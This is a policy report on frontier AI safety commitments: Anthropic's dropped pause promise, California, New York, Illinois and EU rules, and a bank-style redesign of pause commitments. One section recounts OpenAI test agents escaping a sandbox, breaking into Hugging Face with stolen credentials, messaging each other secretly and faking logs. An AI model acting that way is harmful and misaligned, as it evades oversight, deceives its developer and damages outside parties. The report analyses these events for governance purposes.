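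Version 3.4 clarifies that the overall pace has to double. If other sources of progress slowed to a threefold gain a year and research done by AI brought the total back up to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it. The threshold still wouldn't be crossed, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a constant pace doesn't show that. The definition is defensible, but it is harder to meet than the alternative, and Anthropic could choose it without anyone else's approval.

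### Why Anthropic did it

Anthropic's official reason for revising its commitments is competition. It says that if it paused while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that the federal government had shown little interest in safety, and that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. RAND, a research organization, says that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

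Holden Karnofsky, the early advocate of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a fuller argument, much of which depends on what he calls the grey zone. A company enters this zone when it can no longer show that a model is safe, and leaves it when it can convince other people that the model is dangerous. Anthropic entered it for biological weapons in May 2025. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

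Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded, and that its competitors would raise money and hire people during the pause. He doubts that they would pause too, because several companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity.

His other main argument is that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Bank managers face the same temptation when an honest estimate of their subsidiaries' needs would bring the bankruptcy filing closer. Bank regulators responded by checking the estimates, whereas Anthropic removed most of the consequences of crossing a threshold.

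Karnofsky does credit the old policy with making Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks much stronger, since many teams had to cooperate on something they would otherwise have put off. He thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. In his view, Anthropic could not protect its models against state-backed thieves in time without a pause that might last years, so that goal led to either desperate projects or vague hopes that the threshold was far away.

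The competition argument is strongest if governments won't act, and that assumption soon looked weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that in June the US government in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. If a government can hold back two leading companies in the same month, it can at least reduce the disadvantage of stopping first.

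### How firm was the old promise?

The old policy had always contained an escape clause. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives their own views. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader next version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

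A footnote had made the promise conditional on competitors' behavior since 2024, but many people who followed Anthropic closely had the impression that it was unconditional. Zvi Mowshowitz collects some of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the skeptic of not having read the policy.

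Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy made the lines clear, and that he never claimed Anthropic couldn't move them. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more, saying that many colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 had given "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression, but in the LessWrong discussion of his post he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans as a result.

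The legalistic defence is correct that Anthropic was free to change the document, as anyone who read all of it could see. But a commitment is supposed to tell people what a company will do even when doing it hurts its business, and Anthropic's staff used this one to answer critics who doubted the company would follow through. Anthropic gained trust because people read the commitment as firm, and it later relied on its freedom to change it.

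### Two verdicts on the new policy

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to like it more. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its extra contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other leading company explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

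They mainly worry that Anthropic still evaluates its own performance, and that other companies will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They point out that Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that it is better to announce early that a promise will be broken than to break it quietly later, but he is much harsher about the consequences. He argues that voluntary commitments work because people get angry when a company breaks them, so Anthropic can't treat that anger as another reason to stop making them. In his view, nothing in the new policy counts as a commitment, because the company has shown that it will revise whatever becomes too inconvenient. He also expects "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse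 for going ahead with almost anything.

Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would never pause for an extended period at significant cost, and said he would publicly admit he was wrong if it did.

### November 2026

The new policy had its first serious test within nine months. On November 5, METR published its outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered part of the August report and for which Anthropic had given it extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR made this disagreement public but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

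Five days later, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company had said the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the research was heading.

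Karnofsky can fairly cite this as support, since Anthropic declared a threshold crossed based on a forecast when doing so no longer meant an automatic pause. His critics can also cite it, because if his reading of the old policy is right, a finding like this would have required a pause or slowdown, and Anthropic dropped that promise less than a year before it would have mattered. The comparison is inexact because the definition had changed in the meantime.

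On November 18, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by Max Tegmark, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, a technology the company warns about, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) and The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited the February decision on pausing. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree more that Anthropic is inconsistent than on what it should do instead.

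On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company was pausing, which counts against the view that only a binding promise would make it stop. But holding back a release is a much smaller step than halting training, and a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. In early December it was too soon to say whether the pause would be long or expensive enough to meet Mowshowitz's test. It is also unclear what caused the pause. If it was the public criticism, the anger that Mowshowitz wanted to preserve still had some effect without a formal promise.

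### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind retreat too?

ARI claims that all three leading developers have recently retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them, but it doesn't list what each company did. The claim is plainly true of Anthropic.

The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. It replaced its 2023 limit of "medium" risk with a test of whether safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the danger. The new wording sounds vaguer but may not have given OpenAI much more discretion, because it assigned the risk ratings itself under the old system. OpenAI more clearly loosened its commitments by allowing itself to adjust safeguards in response to a rival, which makes its safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor.

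ARI gives no example of a promise that Google DeepMind broke, so the charge against it is unproven. The company has revised its framework, but a revision can make a framework stricter or looser. Google DeepMind also had less to retreat from, because its first framework didn't commit it to particular safeguards. Counting broken promises is therefore a poor way to compare companies, because the company that promised least will usually have broken the fewest.

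### Banks could not rewrite the standard

Banks revised their living wills many times, but regulators set the standard the plans had to meet. When Wells Fargo's fixes fell short in December 2016, it faced restrictions until it did the missing work. It could not reclassify that work as a recommendation for the whole banking industry.

Regulators have themselves loosened the standard, and the FDIC proposes to loosen it much further. But the FDIC must publish its proposal and take comments before adopting it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the public may see the new version only on the day it takes effect. The process still takes effort, since Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for version 3.0, but only people inside the company could have stopped him.

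The bank rules also applied to all eight of the largest American groups at once, so a bank that kept more cash for its subsidiaries did not lose business to a similar bank that was exempt. This supports Anthropic's claim that one company can't solve the problem alone. It equally supports Williams and Freund's reply that a company which believes this should campaign much harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

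### Is an honest retreat better than an empty promise?

An empty promise can do damage. Legislators who believe that companies will stop on their own have less reason to pass a law requiring it. Investors can be misled in the same way when regulators approve a bank's plan that officials would never dare to use. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure on risk assessments, an empty promise also distorts the evidence that everyone else relies on. If a company is going to abandon a promise, it is better to explain the decision publicly and at length than to drop the promise the night before a launch.

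On the other hand, even people who doubt a promise can be right to oppose its withdrawal. Suppose outsiders had given Anthropic only a one in five chance of honoring its promise to pause. Its leaders would still have had to break their word openly to continue, and Williams and Freund think this would have drawn heavy scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They expect a much weaker reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and goes ahead anyway. Withdrawing the promise also makes later promises less credible, including those from other companies.

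Retreating honestly from the promise is the better choice if the promise was empty. Karnofsky was confident that it was, and wrote that he did not believe any leading company would pause significantly because of a policy like this. The November pause makes that somewhat less certain, since Anthropic held back its newest models without any public obligation to do so. A company willing to do that could probably have kept a narrower promise, such as delaying the general release of any model until an outside reviewer had reported on it.

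## 2025 to 2026: laws that require and police AI safety frameworks

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law to require safety frameworks. It took effect on January 1, 2026, less than eight weeks before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. California can now penalize a company that breaks its own framework, but the state laws do much less about weak frameworks.

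### What the laws require

The three state laws cover the same companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that develops such a model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of its model weights.

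When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this and adds a regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will carry out the law. The office can write rules that require more reporting and can make companies send it their frameworks.

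New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is weaker than a license.

The table compares the state laws with the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
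|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reads the framework | The public | The public, and the new office if it asks | The public and an independent auditor | The EU's AI Office, unredacted |
| What authorities may demand | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The same, plus more reporting by rule | The same as California, plus audit reports | Information, access for testing, new safeguards or withdrawal of a model |
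| May the company change it? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, if it sends the AI Office the new version and its reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### A company can still lower its own bar

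Bank regulators rejected five living wills in 2016, but no official in California, New York or Illinois has express power to reject an AI safety framework for being too weak. A state's attorney general can sue a company that publishes no framework or an incomplete one, makes misleading statements about its risks, or fails to follow its framework. Living wills have no equivalent to this penalty-backed review of whether a company follows its plan.

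The law gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. Suppose one company promises to stop training any model that scores above 50 on a certain test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both keep training models that score 60, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies already wrote vague commitments before the law took effect.

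The first company could also raise its limit to 70 before running the test. SB 53 lets a company make such a change without permission, but requires it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let the company release the model in the meantime. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

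Some parts of SB 53 go beyond requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. A company can't claim that its safeguards work when its own tests show otherwise, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. They are also protected if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has followed its framework. An employee could therefore warn the state that a framework was inadequate, although the state couldn't order the company to improve it.

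The penalties are small. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the framework duty covers, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that would lose billions by delaying a model has little reason to fear these fines, though repeated violations would add up, and a lawsuit could still hurt a company that is trying to win customers or sell shares.

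### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require such audits.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

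From 2028, an outside auditor with access to internal records would look for lapses like Anthropic's late tests, which the company reported in 2024. But the auditor would not have to decide whether a company's tests are good enough to reveal a dangerous model, and would recommend only ways to improve compliance.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. It can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. State officials have a right to see the report, but the company may redact the same kinds of information as it may for the public.

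Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins points out that ordinary auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

### Can European officials reject a framework?

ARI says that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately, and the texts of the three state laws support this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, describes the state laws as covering "transparency, safety frameworks, and incident reporting", a list that doesn't include a standard of adequacy.

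ARI's claim is too broad if it includes Europe. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so they must reduce these risks as well as document them. Companies can sign the Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of complying, which the European Commission assesses.

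The Code asks each signatory to write a framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. At least once a year, the company must itself assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and send the results to the AI Office.

The Commission can also test a model. If it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, it can require more safeguards, restrict the model's sale, or have the company withdraw it. Officials can therefore find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company has kept every promise, though they don't vote on plans as American bank regulators do. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

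The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses them. The Code also lets a company define acceptable risk for itself. The Commission would have to show why that definition was wrong, and bank regulators struggled to do something similar before they wrote detailed guidance in 2016.

### How OpenAI's models broke out

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from one of its internal tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

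OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to KQED, it kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated group of computers whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software from public sites. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

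Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an outside investigation in late August. The agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

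OpenAI let the investigators look at only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The public therefore learned a lot about the agents' behavior but much less about whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. New York and Illinois use the same definition but allow 72 hours. It covers four kinds of event:

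1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

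Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena worked through its conditions in July. They thought it was uncertain whether the deception condition was met, because the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk.

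The law's exception covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. A test of hacking ability doesn't fall within it just because it is a safety test. KQED overstates the exception when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings later that month. Faked activity logs make the deception much easier to show than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote. The law also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the incident showed one. Hundreds of agents cooperating in a real break-in is at least some evidence that it did.

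The definition has a deeper problem, because a company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether a model deceived it or whether the danger has grown. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law shouldn't require a company to have this information before reporting an incident, since incident reports are supposed to produce it. Even a mandatory report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report serious losses of control before anyone is hurt, and would give officials the power to ask follow-up questions.

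Researchers at different kinds of institutions agree that the state laws have a reporting gap. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* concluded that none of the three laws would have required a report of the incident. It also said OpenAI should explain when it first knew of the escape and why it took so long to notice.

European law has a similar weakness. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty's scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

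### An investigation and a complaint

At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had been in force for seven months. It does not require any agency to routinely check whether companies follow their frameworks, so a violation may stay hidden until a journalist, an employee or an accident reveals it.

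Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident that month. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

A subpoena could produce evidence on questions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to ask, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI broke the law. Members of Congress had already demanded records from OpenAI with little success. SB 53 didn't require an incident report, but it may still matter here because it requires a framework to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. If OpenAI broke its own rules on this, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

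The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint on September 14 in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The complaint should be much easier to settle than an argument about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, since anyone can check whether the assessments were published. OpenAI might still dispute what counts as a published assessment, because SB 53 lets a company put the required summaries in a longer document.

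The complaint also illustrates the incentive to be vague. The Midas Project could make it only because OpenAI had promised something specific.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. After the break-in, the company asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. This change is welcome, though a company already under investigation has an obvious reason to look cooperative.

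### Washington intervenes without a rulebook

At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. ARI calls the limits the administration placed that month on Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

These interventions delayed the public release of particular models, which no state law allows. They also show that officials will sometimes act against leading companies without waiting for a disaster. But Zhang doubts that bank regulators will use their powers in a panic. The officials in June were restraining products that most customers didn't yet depend on, which is much easier than shutting down something people already use.

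But the government had no legal standard for deciding which models to hold back or when to release them. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined procedure, with penalties that don't depend on "political whims". The companies are in some ways worse off than the eleven banks that received letters in 2014, because those banks could at least consult a statute. An administration that can hold back a dangerous model without explaining its standard can also release a dangerous model or punish a company it dislikes.

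Delaying a model's release also doesn't limit how the company uses it internally. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack had never been released, so a review required only at release would have come too late. Arnold and Llerena expect companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones and often to have fewer safeguards. They want governments to have much more information about these internal models.

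There are several competing proposals for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one that OpenAI published on June 2, the day after the executive order, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill drafted by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. A federal law could override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. ARI thinks Congress should override state rules only if it replaces them with strong federal ones, and then only narrowly.

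### Should the state write the standard?

Two documents that appeared eight days apart in November 2026 disagree about how far governments should rely on companies to write their own rules.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the basic approach of SB 53. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Officials may lock in bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, but they may act too late if they wait for certainty. The report therefore treats SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for better laws.

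The history of living wills gives this argument some support. American regulators read bank plans for four years before they issued their fullest guidance, and many of its requirements came from faults they found in particular plans. But bank regulators could read everything and order a bank to fix its plan. Under SB 53 the government sees less and can demand less, and the law did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year. So far, the law's supporters have the "trust" half of their approach but little of the "verify" half. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents.

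On November 18 Newsom went further. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations from a state report on which four outside experts had advised. They include:

- **Standards set by the state.** California would write baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
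- **Verified shutdown protocols.** Companies would need a tested way to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- **Limits on self-improving AI.** The state could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.
- **Wider incident reporting.** Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.

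The first of these would bring adequacy review to California. A company could follow its own framework fully and still fail the review if the framework fell below a minimum set by the state. That minimum would be hard to set because test results for AI models are harder to interpret than a bank's cash figures.

The shutdown protocols look more promising because independent verifiers could watch a company try one. A verifier might ask the company to stop every copy of a model on short notice, including copies running in internal tests, and time how long it takes. That would be an operational test like the exercises bank regulators ran in 2024. Verification would be much less useful if it only meant reading the company's description, because a flawed system can look secure in a description, as OpenAI's sandbox presumably did.

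State officials might still hesitate to use the emergency power, especially if the evidence was unclear and competitors' models stayed online. Swiss authorities similarly hesitated to use their plan for Credit Suisse.

Newsom had rejected some of these ideas in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom said it could give people "a false sense of security", according to KQED. Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He had reasons to defend the bill, since he wrote it and was running for Congress, but audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look at its practices before the break-in.

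California has passed two laws that could help with verification. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November recommendations aren't law, and most would need legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to pursue them.

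## Applying the bank record to AI commitments: a worked redesign and its limits

Suppose an AI company promises, "If a model can largely automate AI research, we will pause until safeguards are ready." This leaves the company to decide when a model has reached that point, what a pause involves and when the safeguards are ready. It also doesn't explain how the company would pay for a pause. Bank regulators found similar gaps in the first living wills, and their record suggests ways to fill the gaps here.

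The redesign below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It relies on a reviewer who has legal authority and whom the company neither chooses nor pays.

### Rewriting the promise

In 2012 supervisors told banks to assume calm markets, and the banks also assumed they would find willing buyers. In this redesign, the reviewer therefore chooses the assumptions and has to make them harsh. The company must plan for a pause in which its closest rival keeps training, its largest customer threatens to leave and one of its new safeguards doesn't work.

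The reviewer also changes the scenario every year so that the company can't prepare for only one. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the core structure of the Federal Reserve's stress-test scenarios had changed little in a decade, while the Bank of England and the European Central Bank ran exploratory scenarios every other year. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that an independent technical panel choose the scenarios. Its members would rotate, which would make the panel harder for companies to influence.

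The promise also needs a trigger. "Largely automate" is too vague to act on. JPMorgan's directors had a similar problem in 2016, with a list of actions but no triggers for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, suggests measuring the share of a company's computing that goes to autonomous work, which an auditor can count. It also suggests checking whether human reviewers have time to do their job properly. If ten people working eight-hour days must approve 2,000 results a day, they have about two and a half minutes for each, so work they approve at that speed should still count as autonomous.

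Suppose AI counts as doing most of the research once 80 percent of research computing is autonomous. The share is rising by 5 points a month, the figures take a month to check, and the safeguards need another three months of work. The company works backward from that threshold, as banks have done since 2016. It must start finishing the safeguards at 60 percent and pause at 75 percent if they aren't ready.

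If growth doubles after that, the company reaches 75 percent in six weeks with its safeguards half finished, and its real share may be 85 percent by the time anyone checks the figure. In the 2016 example, the bank's plan failed when withdrawals doubled. The AI company's pause stops the growth, so the company can stay paused until the safeguards are finished. An AI trigger can therefore leave more room for error than a bank's, as long as the company pauses when it reaches the trigger.

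A sudden jump is harder to handle. *The Frontier Scenario*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a fictional year at a company called Unicorn AI, where a new agent system raises the autonomous share of one kind of work by more than 40 percent. A 40 percent rise in a company's overall share would take it from 58 percent, just below the first trigger, to about 81 percent. The company should therefore report any large jump within days and treat it as reaching the trigger for a pause until the reviewer has looked at it.

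The share of computing is also only a proxy, since a company could automate a large amount of trivial work or a small amount of brilliant work. The redesign therefore adds a second trigger, the reviewer's own tests of what the model can do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) recommends a similar combination: measures covering the past few weeks or quarters set the normal level of caution, and a bad test result can raise it immediately.

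Next, the company sets aside what a pause will need, as the largest banks have had to do for resolution since 2016. Suppose it has costs of $1 billion a month and expects revenue to fall to $800 million a month during a pause as customers leave. A six-month pause would leave a gap of $1.2 billion. The company puts this amount in an account it can draw on only during a pause, which resembles the collateral behind a bank's secured support agreement. It also names the staff who will finish the safeguards and reserves computing for them. A pause would free plenty of computers, so any shortage would come in the months of preparation, when the company most wants the computers for training.

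With the reserve, a company can't claim that it can't afford to pause, but it can still be tempted to continue. If staying ahead is worth $10 billion to its investors, $1.2 billion won't change their minds. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it didn't act on its own trigger. Officials might find it hard to seize a bond large enough to matter, though, because they would be taking money from a company that needs it for safeguards.

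Once a year, on a day's notice, the company rehearses a pause in its research. It has 48 hours to stop every research agent and account for every running copy of its models while keeping its customers' services running. It then stays paused for a week, which takes up about 2 percent of the year's research time. Midway through the drill, the reviewer announces that some agents have access the company didn't know about. This surprise is modeled on the 2024 bank reviews, in which an unfamiliar scenario exposed Citigroup's bad forecasts. The drill can show that the company is able to stop, but not that its board would accept a six-month pause.

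The reviewer then publishes one grade for whether the plan is good enough and another for whether the company has followed it. Each grade comes with reasons and a deadline for fixing problems, because banks had to guess what regulators wanted until 2016. A single body issues the grades, because disagreements between the Federal Reserve and the FDIC kept several banks from facing sanctions. The test questions stay secret while they are in use. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) says that more disclosure is better in bank stress tests, but that there can be too much because banks behave strategically.

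Finally, the redesign includes a limited sanction. If the company doesn't fix a serious weakness within 90 days, the reviewer caps the computing power that its agents may use for research at the current level. The same cap applies immediately if the company reaches its trigger and refuses to pause. It is based on the asset cap that regulators threatened to impose on Wells Fargo in December 2016. Officials would have less reason to hesitate because existing customers lose nothing.

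The promise now reads:

> If AI agents use 75 percent of our research computing without meaningful human review, or the reviewer's tests show that a model can do most of our research, we will stop training more capable models and stop using agents to develop them. We will begin preparing to pause when the agents' share reaches 60 percent, with staff, computing and six months of funding already set aside. We will resume when the reviewer finds our safeguards adequate. We will rehearse the pause every year, publish the reviewer's grades and accept a cap on automated research if we fail to make repairs or refuse to pause. We cannot loosen this promise without the reviewer's consent.

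The last sentence is there because banks could revise their plans but not the standard.

Few companies would volunteer for this redesign. Mengesha points out that the benefits of preparing for failure are spread across society, while the company bears the cost. A vague promise also leaves the company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. An outside body would probably have to impose the redesign, and several proposals that borrow from financial regulation would create one with the power to do so.

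### Examiners inside the company

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed something close to the reviewer in the redesign. Under its blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and could never lower the protection they require from one cycle to the next. Only government examiners would check whether a framework met the standards. They would also check whether the company followed its framework, and accredited private firms might eventually help with that.

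Each company would have a standing team of examiners, like the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. In ARI's story, Unicorn AI has ten to twelve examiners, and it notifies them 45 days before it plans to start using a new model internally. A separate federal team then has 30 days to test the model without its safeguards, using tests that Unicorn has never seen. The testers find that the model crosses a hacking threshold, although Unicorn's own tests had placed it just below. The examiners send a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to propose repairs. Under its own framework, it must keep the model out of use in the meantime.

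This would close the largest gap in the state laws by giving officials the power to find a framework too weak. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Examiners stationed at the company full time could spot trouble that a yearly audit would miss, such as an evaluation that used to take six weeks and now takes two.

But the blueprint includes no rehearsal of a pause and no money to pay for one. Unicorn's dispute with the examiners also never becomes public, so outsiders would be as poorly informed as they were about banks before 2016. The tests apply only to a finished model, so Unicorn can train any model it wants.

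ARI proposes an emergency power to halt development, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. An official would still have to decide to use it, and Zhang expects regulators to avoid that decision. ARI wrote the story to illustrate its own plan, so the examiners in it are alert and the company cooperates. Real examiners might grow too friendly with the people they see every day, which is why ARI wants to rotate them and restrict job moves between the regulator and the companies.

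### An early-warning system for the whole industry

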